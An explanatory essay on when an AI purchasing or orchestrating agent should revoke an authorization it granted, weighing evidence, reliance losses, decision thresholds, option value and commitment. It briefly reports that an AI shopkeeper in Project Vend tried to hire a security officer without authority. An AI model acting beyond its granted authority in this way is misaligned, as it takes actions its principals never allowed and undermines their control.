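# When an AI agent should revoke an authorization it has granted

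## Authorizations, reliance and revocation

An authorization permits a named party to do a specified thing, on grounds that the grantor states or leaves implied. For example, a landowner lets a neighbour cross the lawn, or a manager signs off a purchase order. The grantor may now be an AI agent, which is a language model that plans its own steps and acts through software tools. The agent grants authorizations on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and other people and programs then act on them. Sometimes, after they have started, new evidence suggests that the agent should never have given the authorization. The agent then has to decide whether to revoke it, which means ending it for the future.

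A manufacturer's purchasing agent might authorize a supplier to start a custom batch of parts, partly because the supplier holds a safety certificate. The supplier buys materials to the firm's specification. The agent then receives a report suggesting that the certificate may be forged. If the report is right, letting the order stand could lead the firm to fit unsafe parts, but if it is wrong, cancelling would leave an honest supplier with materials it could not easily resell.

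The firm here is the principal, and the purchasing agent is the grantor. The supplier is a counterparty, as is anyone else who acts on the authorization, including a subcontractor the supplier has hired. A premise is a fact on which the authorization depended when the agent gave it, such as the certificate being genuine. The supplier's reliance loss is what it would lose on the materials if the agent withdrew the authorization.

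### How an authorization differs from a prediction, a promise and an instruction

Software engineers use several related words more narrowly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the resources a party may reach and the effects it may produce. A grant, or authorization, passes part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. An approval is also an authorization in the ordinary sense, since it lets someone do a particular thing. Authentication establishes only who is asking. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. For example, proof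 that a message came from the supplier would not settle whether the supplier should start work.

An authorization can be extremely precise. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes an approval that ties "one exact effect to one exact state". Its example is permission to publish a make-up quiz. The approval specifies the course, the student, the opening and closing times and a digital fingerprint of the questions, and it requires that the student has made no attempt yet and that the quiz is still unpublished. The program checks all this again just before it acts, and the approval lapses after fifteen minutes. The slides list "An approval, once given, stays valid until it is used" among common misunderstandings. Commercial authorizations are seldom this precise. The purchasing agent probably never wrote "provided the certificate is genuine", so someone has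 to work out afterwards whether the order depended on the certificate being genuine.

An authorization changes what the other party may do. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), called the ability to do this a normative power, meaning the ability to confer or revoke rights, or to impose or repeal duties, by acts intended to have that result. If the agent had only predicted that the supplier would deliver safe parts, the report on the certificate would give it a reason to change the prediction, and it would need to do nothing else. But evidence against a premise does not usually end an authorization by itself, because someone with the power to end it has to use that power. Zhou and Zhang make a related point that documents an agent retrieves during a task can supply facts for its decisions without having any authority to approve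 things. The report on the certificate is likewise evidence for the agent to weigh and does not itself cancel the authorization.

Owens's *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* describes a promise as binding the person who makes it and a command as binding someone else. A bare permission does not oblige the recipient to do anything. A neighbour with permission to cross a lawn may stay at home, whereas a sub-agent instructed to deploy code fails in its task if it does nothing.

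Permissions also differ from promises in that the person who gives one can usually take it back. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, imagines that Bethany tells him he may take a shortcut across her lawn, then withdraws the offer because she wrongly believes he stole her garden gnome. He must keep off, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later agree that he could have crossed. Had Bethany promised to help him move house, she could not have freed herself by saying she took it back. Dougherty explains the difference by what the rules do for people. Being able to withdraw consent lets people correct mistakes as they learn more, and it is usually easier to find out what someone consents to now than what they agreed to last week. He makes an exception for binding contracts, where the balance of reasons favours holding people to their word when the other party relies heavily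 on it and the consenter has little to lose, as when a landlord lets a flat. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable but accepts that consent over property need not be, and gives gifts as an example. A purchase order concerns property and money, so whoever issues one is not automatically as free to revoke it as Bethany is to withdraw her permission.

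One act can also be both a permission and a promise. The standard example in English-style land law is a contractual licence to enter land for a particular purpose or period. According to *Licences and Proprietary Estoppel*, a court may read into such a licence an unstated term that the owner will not revoke it before the purpose is complete, and may stop an owner who tries. Singh (1999) similarly holds, in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, that a software agent that permits something commits itself to allowing it. When the purchasing agent tells the supplier to go ahead, it permits the supplier to make parts to the firm's design, and very probably also promises that the firm will take the parts and pay for them.

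### AI agents as grantors

In coding tools, AI agents already authorize the actions of other agents. An orchestrator, which divides a job among sub-agents, may let one of them deploy new code to a live website because the tests passed, then learn an hour later that a test was faulty. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can send requests for approval to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the reviewer decides only on actions that already needed approval and the coding agent's limits don't change. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a comparable arrangement as the standard setting on most of its plans, with an automated classifier checking each action. An engineering director quoted by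 InfoQ (2026) said that "the AI is now the approver, not just the actor." InfoQ also describes how Claude Code checks a task before handing it to a sub-agent and reviews the sub-agent's whole history when it returns. The second check can reveal that the task should not have been delegated, but only after the sub-agent has finished it.

An agent may also have to decide whether to revoke a refund. Suppose a service agent tells a customer that a refund is approved, the customer orders a replacement elsewhere, and a delivery record then suggests that the original claim was false. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which AI agents ran small shops in the company's offices, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash ruled on the shopkeeper agent's requests to treat customers leniently. It denied more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many, and the number of refunds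 tripled.

In the same experiment, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, forbids such contracts. Cash then dropped the plan. This case was easy because the evidence was decisive and the agents had not yet collected firm quotes from suppliers. The supplier example is harder because the evidence is doubtful and the counterparty has already spent money.

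The situation is different when a human withdraws permission from an agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that users should be able to end an agent's access to their account whenever they like, and that doing so should cancel its credentials and stop its pending actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a user's grant to an agent remains valid as the agent learns new skills and changes its ways of working. Easy revocation is attractive in these cases because the authority belongs to the user and the agent has not spent its own money in reliance on the grant. When an agent is the grantor, however, it uses authority borrowed from its principal, and the party it authorizes may be a business with bills to pay.

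Both kinds of revocation can arise in the same chain of authorizations. Suppose a firm withdraws its purchasing agent's authority on Tuesday, but because of a software delay the agent places an order on Wednesday with a supplier who doesn't know about the withdrawal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at common law a principal who has presented an agent as authorized stays bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. The firm must therefore still honour the order.

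### The possible responses to new evidence

Much new information requires no response. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats a change as relevant if the authorization rests on what changed, however large or small the change is. The supplier might move its headquarters to another country without affecting any premise of the order, while a single wrong digit in its certificate number could matter a great deal.

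When the news does bear on a premise, the agent has more choices than cancelling or carrying on.

| Response | What the agent does | In the supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves the authorization as it stands | Lets production continue |
| Investigate | Looks for better evidence | Asks the certifying body whether it issued the certificate |
| Suspend | Halts the authorization while it checks | Tells the supplier to stop work until the certifying body replies |
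| Narrow | Reduces what the authorization covers | Lets the supplier finish the parts but not ship them |
| Revoke | Ends the authorization for the future | Tells the supplier to stop for good |
| Reverse | Undoes what someone has already done under it | Sends back parts that have arrived |
| Compensate | Makes good some or all of the reliance loss | Pays for the materials |
| Refer to the principal | Passes the decision up | Sends the report to the firm's head of purchasing |

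An agent will often combine these, by investigating during a suspension or compensating after revoking. A suspension has costs too, since the supplier's machines and staff may stand idle in the meantime.

Revoking and reversing are separate because revocation affects only what happens afterwards. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, a paper on how people take back promises, orders and other speech acts, says that a retraction is "retrospective" but not "retroactive". It ends the earlier act's force, but it cannot make it true that the act never had any. Nor does it remove the practical consequences. After the agent cancels the order, the supplier still owns the materials, and dealing with that loss takes a further step.

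Caponetto distinguishes retraction from annulment, which declares that an act was void from the start, like a wedding conducted by a fake priest. A firm that learned of a forged certificate might prefer to say that the order was never valid, since the supplier would then have had nothing to rely on. Whether it could say so would depend on the terms of the order and who knew of the forgery. Without such a flaw, the agent's act is a revocation, and the supplier was entitled to proceed until it learned of it.

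Revocation requires that the other party hear of it. On Caponetto's account, a person cannot take back a promise to meet a friend at the airport by saying so alone on the couch, because the friend has to recognise that the promise is off. An agent that marks an authorization "revoked" in its own database but sends no message has done roughly the same thing. To prevent anything, the message must also arrive before the commit point, the last moment at which anyone can still withhold the effect.

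### Wrongful revocation and wrongful persistence

An agent makes a wrongful revocation if it cancels the order when the certificate is genuine and the order should have stood. Wrongful persistence is leaving the order in place when the certificate is forged and the order should have ended.

An agent that never revokes an authorization never commits wrongful revocation, but it commits wrongful persistence whenever an authorization's premise fails. An agent that revokes at the first hint of trouble avoids wrongful persistence but commits many wrongful revocations. Neither has shown any judgement about evidence, so a long run without a mistaken revocation is poor grounds for trusting an agent. Better grounds would be that it revokes more often when the premise has failed than when it has not. The revocation threshold, which is how probable a failed premise must be before revoking becomes the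 better choice, depends on how much harm each error does.

In some areas one of the errors is plainly worse. Sun argues that people should need few reasons and little composure to withdraw consent to something done to their bodies, because acting on someone without consent wrongs them and holding back generally does not. The argument depends on holding back being harmless, but the purchasing agent may harm the supplier by holding back, and may harm whoever uses the parts by carrying on.

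An agent also needs some protection against changing its mind for no reason. Singh held that software agents' commitments should in general be revocable, but warned that cancelling them arbitrarily would defeat the point of having them. Thomas Hobbes offered a stricter test in a seventeenth-century passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He held that when no government can enforce an agreement, one side's fear about the other voids it only if the fear arises from "some new fact" or other sign after the agreement was made. He reasoned that a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise should not excuse them from keeping it. The test is sensible if new evidence of earlier events also counts, as it must in the supplier's case, where any forgery took place before the order and only the report is new. If the purchasing agent had read the same report before placing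 the order and had gone ahead anyway, reading it again would be a weak reason to cancel.

### Why being right about the evidence may not be enough

Suppose the report is correct and the agent has good reason to believe it. The agent may still have no right to revoke.

An agent's own instructions may not let it revoke an authorization it has granted. A firm can let an agent place orders up to a certain value but keep cancellations for its legal department, since a cancelled contract can lead to a lawsuit. Surapani and colleagues treat human users as the source of legitimate authority, rank the operator, the orchestrating agent, sub-agents and tools below them, and require every action further down to stay within what the human delegated. Agents sometimes overstep such limits. After reports of shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend tried to hire an employee as a security officer at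 $10 an hour, until someone pointed out that it had no authorization to employ people.

The authorization may also belong to somebody else. Caponetto holds that people can retract only their own acts, though a new spokesperson can retract on behalf of the same organisation. In 2018, for example, Amnesty International's secretary general signed the letter withdrawing an award that the organisation had given Aung San Suu Kyi in 2009, before he held the post. By the same reasoning, a new purchasing agent could revoke an order that its predecessor placed for the firm, but not one that another company placed with the same supplier, even if the agent was sure of the forgery.

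The order also contains a promise to pay. Singh distinguishes cancelling a commitment, which the party who made it does within the rules of the group, from releasing someone from it, which is up to the party who received it or the group as a whole. An agent that has promised payment therefore has no standing to release itself just because it has become convinced that the promise was unwise. The contract may settle part of the question of standing, for instance by giving the supplier ten days to produce a valid certificate before the firm can withdraw. During those ten days the agent cannot cancel, even if it is correct about the forgery. It can refuse to authorize a further batch and send the report to someone at the firm who knows what the contract allows.

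## How strong the contrary evidence must be

The purchasing agent can cancel the order once the probability that the supplier's certificate is forged exceeds the revocation threshold, even if the agent isn't certain. A short calculation with invented figures illustrates how to find that threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Let B be the gain from the order if the authorization was sound, and H the harm if it was a mistake and the agent lets it stand. R is the reliance loss, which here is the money the supplier has spent on materials it cannot resell. Let p be the probability that the authorization was a mistake, given everything the agent now knows. B, H and R are in the same units, such as thousands of dollars, and a dollar lost counts equally whoever loses it.

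If the agent keeps the order, it brings the gain B with probability 1 − p and the harm H with probability p, so keeping is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. If the agent revokes, there is no gain and no harm, but the supplier loses its materials, so revoking is worth −R. Revoking is therefore better when

p > (B + R) / (B + H)

Suppose the order would bring a gain of 10 and unsafe parts would cause harm of 90. Before the supplier has spent anything, the threshold for cancelling is 10/100, or 0.10. Once the supplier has spent 20 on materials, it is 30/100, or 0.30. A report of a 20% chance of forgery would therefore justify cancelling on the day the agent placed the order, but not a week later, when the supplier had already bought the materials.

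The supplier's spending raises the threshold because revoking now wastes the materials for certain, whereas keeping the order does harm only if the certificate is a forgery. The spending does not make the certificate more likely to be genuine. In this example, each extra thousand dollars the supplier spends in reliance on the order raises the threshold by one percentage point. A greater harm lowers it. If unsafe parts would do harm of 990 instead of 90, the threshold with the same materials at stake would be only 0.03.

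How strong a report must be also depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose that 2% of such certificates are forgeries. By Bayes' rule, the agent should multiply the odds of a forgery by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a report would be if the certificate were forged than if it were genuine. Starting from odds of 2 to 98, the agent needs a ratio of about 5.4 to reach the threshold of 0.10 and 21 to reach 0.30. An anonymous tip might well have a ratio below 21, since a competitor could send one about an honest supplier. A statement from the certifying body that it never issued the certificate would probably have a ratio above 21.

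### Whose losses count

The formula above counts the supplier's loss whether or not the certificate is genuine. That makes sense if the loser is innocent either way, like a subcontractor who knew nothing about the certificate. But if the supplier forged the certificate itself, the firm may decide that the supplier's wasted materials should not weigh against cancelling. Revoking then costs R only when the certificate is genuine, so it is worth −(1 − p)R, and the threshold becomes

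(B + R) / (B + R + H)

With R at 20, this is 30/120, or 0.25 instead of 0.30. The difference is small here but grows with the reliance loss.

| Reliance loss (R) | Threshold if the loss always counts | Threshold if only an innocent supplier's loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 200 | Never revoke | 0.70 |

If the loss always counts, the threshold reaches 1 when the reliance loss equals the harm. If the loss is greater than the harm, the agent should keep the order even if it is certain of the forgery, because cancelling would do more damage than the parts would. This may be right when the people who would lose are innocent and the defect is minor, but it would also let a dishonest supplier protect its order from cancellation by quickly buying a lot of materials. If only an innocent supplier's loss counts, the threshold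 always stays below 1, so strong enough evidence can always justify revoking. Which losses deserve protection is a question for ethics and law.

In each figure, the agent also has to count only what its decision can still change. If the firm has already fitted half the parts, cancelling the rest of the order will not undo the harm from those, so H should cover only the remaining half. R should likewise leave out any money the supplier would lose even if the order went ahead. The threshold may be higher late in a production run, because the supplier has spent a lot and little of the harm can still be prevented.

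### What it is worth to check first

The agent could also telephone the certifying body. At p = 0.2, with R = 20 counted in either case, keeping the order has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, and revoking it has an expected value of −20. If the agent had to choose at once, it should keep the order, because the expected loss is smaller.

If the agent could first learn whether the certificate was genuine, it would keep the order if so and revoke the order if not. Its average payoff would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is 14 more than if it kept the order without checking. All of the gain comes from the one case in five where the certificate is forged, because the agent then loses 20 instead of 90.

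The figure of 14 is a maximum, because it assumes an answer that is free, immediate and always right. A less reliable answer can still be worth a lot. Suppose the certifying body has no record of any forged certificate, but has also lost its records for one genuine certificate in ten. A reply of "no record" would raise the probability of a forgery from 20% to about 71%, and the agent should cancel the order. Asking would be worth 11.6. A check that could raise the probability to at most 25% would be worth nothing, since the agent would keep the order whatever the answer.

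Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease and can treat the patient, hold off or order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between, where the test is worth its risks. The supplier example also has two thresholds. If a call to the certifying body costs 5 in staff time and delay, the agent should call when p is between about 0.07 and 0.83, keep the order without calling when p is lower, and revoke without calling when p is higher.

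Checking is most valuable at the revocation threshold, p = 0.30, where the true answer is worth 21. At p = 0.50 the agent is most uncertain about the certificate, but the answer is worth only 15. The agent would cancel anyway at that point, so checking helps only by stopping it from cancelling a genuine order.

The supplier may keep spending while the agent checks. If that would raise the supplier's loss from 20 to 30, the value of waiting for the result falls from 4 to 2. A suspension would prevent the extra spending, so the agent should order one if idle machines and staff would cost less than 2. Otherwise it should let the supplier keep working during the check.

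### Waiting when one choice cannot be undone

An agent that keeps the order today can usually still cancel it tomorrow. If it cancels today, the supplier may sell the materials and take on other work, and the order may be impossible to reinstate. In the 1970s, economists began to work out the value of keeping a choice open by studying decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its expected net benefit, and so justify restricting it.

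Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a choice about land. Someone can develop a tract now, which is permanent, or preserve it and choose again in a second period, when they will know what each course is worth. A conventional analysis picks the course with the higher average future benefit. This undervalues preservation, because a person who waits can pick whichever course turns out better. Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision maker learns something by it.

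The same reasoning applies to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a factory that costs $800 to build, has no other use and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building today has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this approach in a 1994 book, comparing an investment opportunity to a financial option that its holder uses up by investing.

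The revocation threshold likewise assumes that the agent makes a final choice now, so it can give the wrong answer when the agent could wait. At p = 0.4 and R = 20, keeping the order for good is worth −30 and revoking it is worth −20, so an agent that must decide now should revoke. Suppose, however, that the certifying body is certain to reply within a week, before the firm fits any parts, and that the supplier will spend another 5 in that time. Waiting for the reply is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25, or −4, which is much better than revoking now or keeping the order for good. If the firm were going to fit the parts tomorrow, the reply would come after the commit point and the agent should revoke today.

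*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the environmental and business versions of this idea measure different things, though Fisher had presented them as equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's environmental version measures the value of learning, given that the decision maker waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's business version measures the net gain from being able to wait, after deducting what the best immediate choice would have brought. The value of learning can therefore be positive even when waiting is a mistake. In the supplier example at p = 0.2, learning the truth is worth 14, but if waiting for it would cost 16 in idle machinery, the agent should decide at once.

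Delay can also do permanent damage. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a government that could cut pollution now or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. Cutting it would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion, but pollution emitted in the meantime would linger. Under one set of assumptions, waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected pollution damage, so the government should wait. If the pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. The purchasing agent is in a similar position if cancelling would bankrupt the supplier and delay would let unsafe parts into a product, so it shouldn't decide to wait just because cancelling is irreversible.

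Acting at once is more attractive when the action is easier to undo. In Pindyck's first case, the government should also act now if it could later abandon the policy and recover 90% of the cost. By the same reasoning, an agent may need less evidence to suspend an order than to cancel it, if the supplier can restart cheaply. Pindyck adds that firms and consumers would probably delay some of their spending if they knew the government might reverse the policy. Reliance losses therefore depend partly on how readily the agent revokes. This gives the agent one strategic reason to limit its own freedom to reconsider.

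There is some evidence that the value of waiting can be modest in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a 2002 study in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. But uncertainty affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. Similarly, a purchasing agent may gain more from a good estimate of the harm from unsafe parts than from calculating more precisely when to act.

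### When other decisions depend on the authorization

Other plans probably depend on the supplier's order. The firm may have booked assembly workers for the week the parts arrive and promised its own customers a delivery date. If the certificate turns out to be forged, the agent could change part of this arrangement or replace all of it.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) analyses whether an agent that finds its plan broken halfway through should repair the damaged part, make a new plan from scratch or give up the goal. The paper is about plans, so applying its results to authorizations is an inference. Repairing roughly corresponds to narrowing an authorization, and replanning to revoking it and issuing a different one. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses possible holdings whose value the paper's themes could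 affect. The paper contains proofs and computer checks of them, but Tewari fitted no parameters to data and ran no experiments on agents.

In the model, if an action fails, the agent must re-examine every later action that relied on it, directly or through others. The "depth" of the damage is the share of the plan it must re-examine. When one action fails at random, the expected number to re-examine, including the failed action, is one plus the number of dependent pairs divided by the number of actions. In a plan of 30 steps where each depends on the one before, that is 15.5 steps on average. In three separate chains of ten steps it is 5.5, and if no step depends on another it is 1. An orchestrating agent that grants 30 approvals, each resting on the last, can expect a single bad premise to undermine about half of them. This count is an upper limit, because a broken step may have a substitute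 that serves the later steps equally well.

Tewari assumes that repair becomes costlier and gives a poorer result as the damage gets deeper, while the cost of a new plan stays the same. It follows that the agent should repair shallow damage and replace the plan when the damage is deep, unless giving up would be better than both. Replacing the plan also disturbs more of what other people have arranged. Tewari represents this with a stability price, a charge for every action by which the new plan differs from the old one. Even if the repaired plan is worse, the agent should prefer it when the stability price is at least

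(quality lost by repairing + cost of repairing − cost of replanning) / (actions changed by replanning − actions changed by repairing)

The paper's baseline case is a plan of 30 actions. If the damage reaches a depth of 0.6, the two choices compare as follows.

| | Repair | Replan |
|---|---|---|
| Quality lost, compared with the best new plan | 3.72 | 0 |
| Cost of making the change | 3.25 | 3.00 |
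| Total before the stability price | 6.97 | 3.00 |
| Actions changed | 4.5 | 24 |

Repairing is worse than replanning by 3.97 but changes 19.5 fewer actions, so it is justified once the stability penalty per changed action reaches 3.97/19.5, or about 0.20. With no penalty, the agent should switch from repairing to replanning when the depth of the damage reaches about 0.32. If the penalty is above about 0.67, repairing is better however deep the damage is. This resembles the case where the supplier's reliance loss is so large that no evidence could justify cancelling, although in Tewari's model the agent can still give up the goal altogether.

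In the model, the system's designer sets the stability price. A firm would have to estimate how much its suppliers and staff lose when the agent changes its arrangements. In the baseline case, the agent should replan if the average loss is 0.10 per changed action and repair if it is 0.25. An average may be a poor guide, because one cancelled order can ruin a small subcontractor while a dozen changed delivery dates cost almost nothing. Tewari acknowledges that using the same price for every change is an approximation.

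### Whether reliance is the only reason to keep a plan

A language model can write a new plan with little computation, and Tewari considers the limit where replanning takes none. In the baseline case at depth 0.6, this raises the stability price that justifies repair from 0.20 to about 0.36. If the stability price is also zero, the agent should discard its plan at every disturbance. Tewari concludes that, in this limit, an agent should keep its old plan only for the sake of those who rely on it.

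The conclusion holds in the basic model, which assumes that a new plan always works and is the best one available. It no longer holds in an appendix to the same paper, where new plans can fail. Suppose that replanning is free, nobody else relies on the plan and a new plan fails 10% of the time. If a working plan is worth 40 and the fallback after a failure is worth 20, a new plan is worth 38 on average. If repair always succeeds at the baseline costs, it is worth more than 38 as long as the damage is shallower than about 0.24. The agent then has a reason to keep the old plan even though nobody else relies on it, because the new one might not work.

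When an agent revokes an authorization, the replacement can have faults of its own. If a purchasing agent drops a supplier over a doubtful certificate, the next supplier's certificate may be no better, and the agent will know less about that supplier's work. An agent that assumed every new order would be flawless would cancel too often, even if it fully accounted for what its current supplier would lose.

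### When to do nothing

Tewari also considers plans that gradually go out of date through repeated disturbances. Such a plan still works but takes more resources to run. If every revision also uses some fixed amount of resources, the agent should leave the plan alone while the drift stays within a certain range, even though it would not choose that plan if it were starting afresh. The idea comes from economics. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms delay investing until prices are well above their costs, and also stay in business for long periods while making losses. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) attributes such ranges of inaction to continuing uncertainty combined with decisions that are costly to reverse.

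A simple version of Tewari's model has two periods. An agent that revises its plan now incurs the cost of revision. If it leaves the plan alone, it incurs an extra running cost now, and again in the second period unless a new disturbance arrives. A new disturbance would spoil the revised plan as much as the old one, so the costs after it are the same either way. The agent should therefore leave the plan alone as long as the extra running cost per period is at most R/(2 − p), where R is the cost of revision and p is the probability of a new disturbance. If a revision costs 6, the agent should tolerate an extra running cost of up to 3 per period when no disturbance is coming, and up to 4 when there is an even chance of one.

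Frequent disturbances are a reason for more patience. An agent that expects a second report on the supplier this afternoon has less reason to rewrite the order this morning. Tewari proved this only for two periods. In simulations with more periods, more frequent disturbances widened the range of inaction in 22 of 25 cases. A required review that is the same for every change, such as a meeting the firm must hold before altering an order, also favours leaving the order alone. It does not affect the choice between repairing and replanning, because both require the meeting.

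Small repairs can also accumulate. Tewari assumes that each one makes the plan a little harder to run, just as each amendment to a purchase order can make it harder to tell what the order requires. If this difficulty grows large enough, the agent should replace the plan instead of repairing it again. If it stays small, it may be best to keep repairing the plan indefinitely.

The agent may not know how deep the damage is, and finding out takes effort. Tewari proves that diagnosis has value only if the depths the agent considers possible lie on both sides of the point where the best response changes. If the damage is always deep and a new plan is better than giving up, for example, the agent should replan every time without diagnosing. Suppose instead that the damage is equally likely to be at either of two depths, which are equally far from that point on opposite sides. The value of diagnosis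 is then half of the smaller of two amounts: how much better repair is than the alternative if the damage is shallow, and how much better the alternative is than repair if it is deep.

The same rule works for the supplier's certificate when a forgery is as likely as not (p = 0.50). With R at 20, keeping a genuine order is 30 better than revoking it, and revoking a forged one is 70 better than keeping it. The call to the certifying body is worth half of the smaller amount, or 15.

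## Why an agent may gain by not reopening a decision

The threshold calculation treated the supplier's spending as fixed. In practice, the supplier decides whether to buy materials partly by guessing what the agent will do later. If an agent reopens its decisions whenever that looks worthwhile, suppliers may refuse to rely on it.

### A small reliance game

Suppose a supplier must spend 20 on materials to fill an order and receives 30 if the agent's authorization stands. The supplier makes 10 if the agent keeps the authorization and loses 20 if the agent revokes it. If q is the probability of revocation, the supplier's expected profit is 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q, so it will accept the order only if q is below one third.

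Suppose there are 100 such orders, each worth 10 to the firm if it goes well. In 5 of them, a premise outside the supplier's control is false (for example, the firm's design never passed its stress test), and letting the order stand would cause harm of 90. In another 35, the premises are sound, but after the supplier has bought its materials, a rival offers terms that are better by 2. Neither happens in the remaining 60.

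| The agent's rule | Orders revoked per 100 | Supplier's expected profit per order | Firm's average gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revoke | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Revoke if a premise is false | 5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Revoke if a premise is false or a better offer arrives | 40 | −2 | 0, because suppliers decline |

If suppliers kept accepting orders from the agent in the last row, the firm would average 10.2, since it would get 12 instead of 10 in 35 cases. By pursuing this extra 0.7 per order, the agent loses 9.5, because suppliers see what it is doing and leave. They might instead stay and raise their prices, but to cover a 40% risk of revocation they would need at least 33.3 per completed order, which would lower the firm's average to 8.2.

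An agent can also lose its suppliers by being too cautious. If it receives doubtful tips on 30% of the sound orders and revokes every time, q is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.335, just above the most that suppliers will accept.

### Time inconsistency

An agent that counted the supplier's loss of 20 would not cancel for a gain of 2, but the same problem can arise without selfishness. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that it can arise for a government that wants only what is best for society and knows exactly what its policies will do.

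One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. With patents, the temptation is to withdraw protection rather than provide it. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but a government that always allowed copying would discourage invention.

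Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the government picks the best action in each period, given what people have already done. In their two-period model, people's first decision depends on the policy they expect in the second period. A government choosing in the second period treats that decision as fixed. Finding the best overall plan also requires counting how the later policy affects the earlier decision, and how that decision affects social welfare. Unless one of these effects is zero, choosing afresh in each period gives a worse result than following the best plan. This is the problem of time inconsistency, in which the plan that was best at the start no longer looks best once others have acted on it.

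A purchasing agent can face either temptation. Cancelling for a better offer resembles abolishing a patent after the inventor has done the work. Keeping a dubious order because the supplier has already bought the materials resembles building the levee. As the threshold calculation showed, an agent that always counts such spending lets a supplier protect its order by buying quickly. The agent might do better to announce that it will disregard anything the supplier spends before the certifying body has confirmed the certificate. Keeping that commitment could mean revoking an order even when a supplier that ignored the warning would lose a lot of money.

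Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that people notice any departure from them. They also suggest making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having a new rule take effect only after two years. Similarly, an agent's rule for revoking orders could apply only to orders it places after announcing the rule.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

A firm that will need its suppliers next year has an ordinary reason not to cheat them this year. Philosophers test whether there is any other reason by considering cases where the parties will never deal with each other again.

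In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The traveller offers the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for a lift, payable at home. But the traveller cannot lie convincingly and never does anything that would be worse for themselves. Both know that the traveller would only lose by paying once home, so the stranger refuses. The traveller spends the night in the desert, though paying for a lift would have been far better. Deciding to pay does not help, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do.

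*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele, 1992) quotes a further term of the offer, which lets the person change their mind after receiving the money. By the afternoon they will have the money or not, so drinking can only make them ill. If they foresee at midnight that they will have no reason to drink, they cannot sincerely intend to, and they get nothing.

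The supplier's order is more like the hitchhiker case than the toxin case. The driver crossed a desert relying on a promise, whereas nobody suffers if the toxin isn't drunk. Someone could therefore think that the traveller morally owes the driver the money, but see no reason to drink the toxin.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects from now on. This implies that the traveller should not pay after arriving, and that the person with the million dollars should not drink. Defenders of the theory can agree that it would have been better to be more trustworthy. They recommend becoming so beforehand, if possible, but deny that this makes the later payment rational.

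In a discussion of self-interest, Parfit argues that a disposition can be worth having even though the acts it produces are irrational. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational even though what he does under its influence is crazy, which Parfit calls "rational irrationality".

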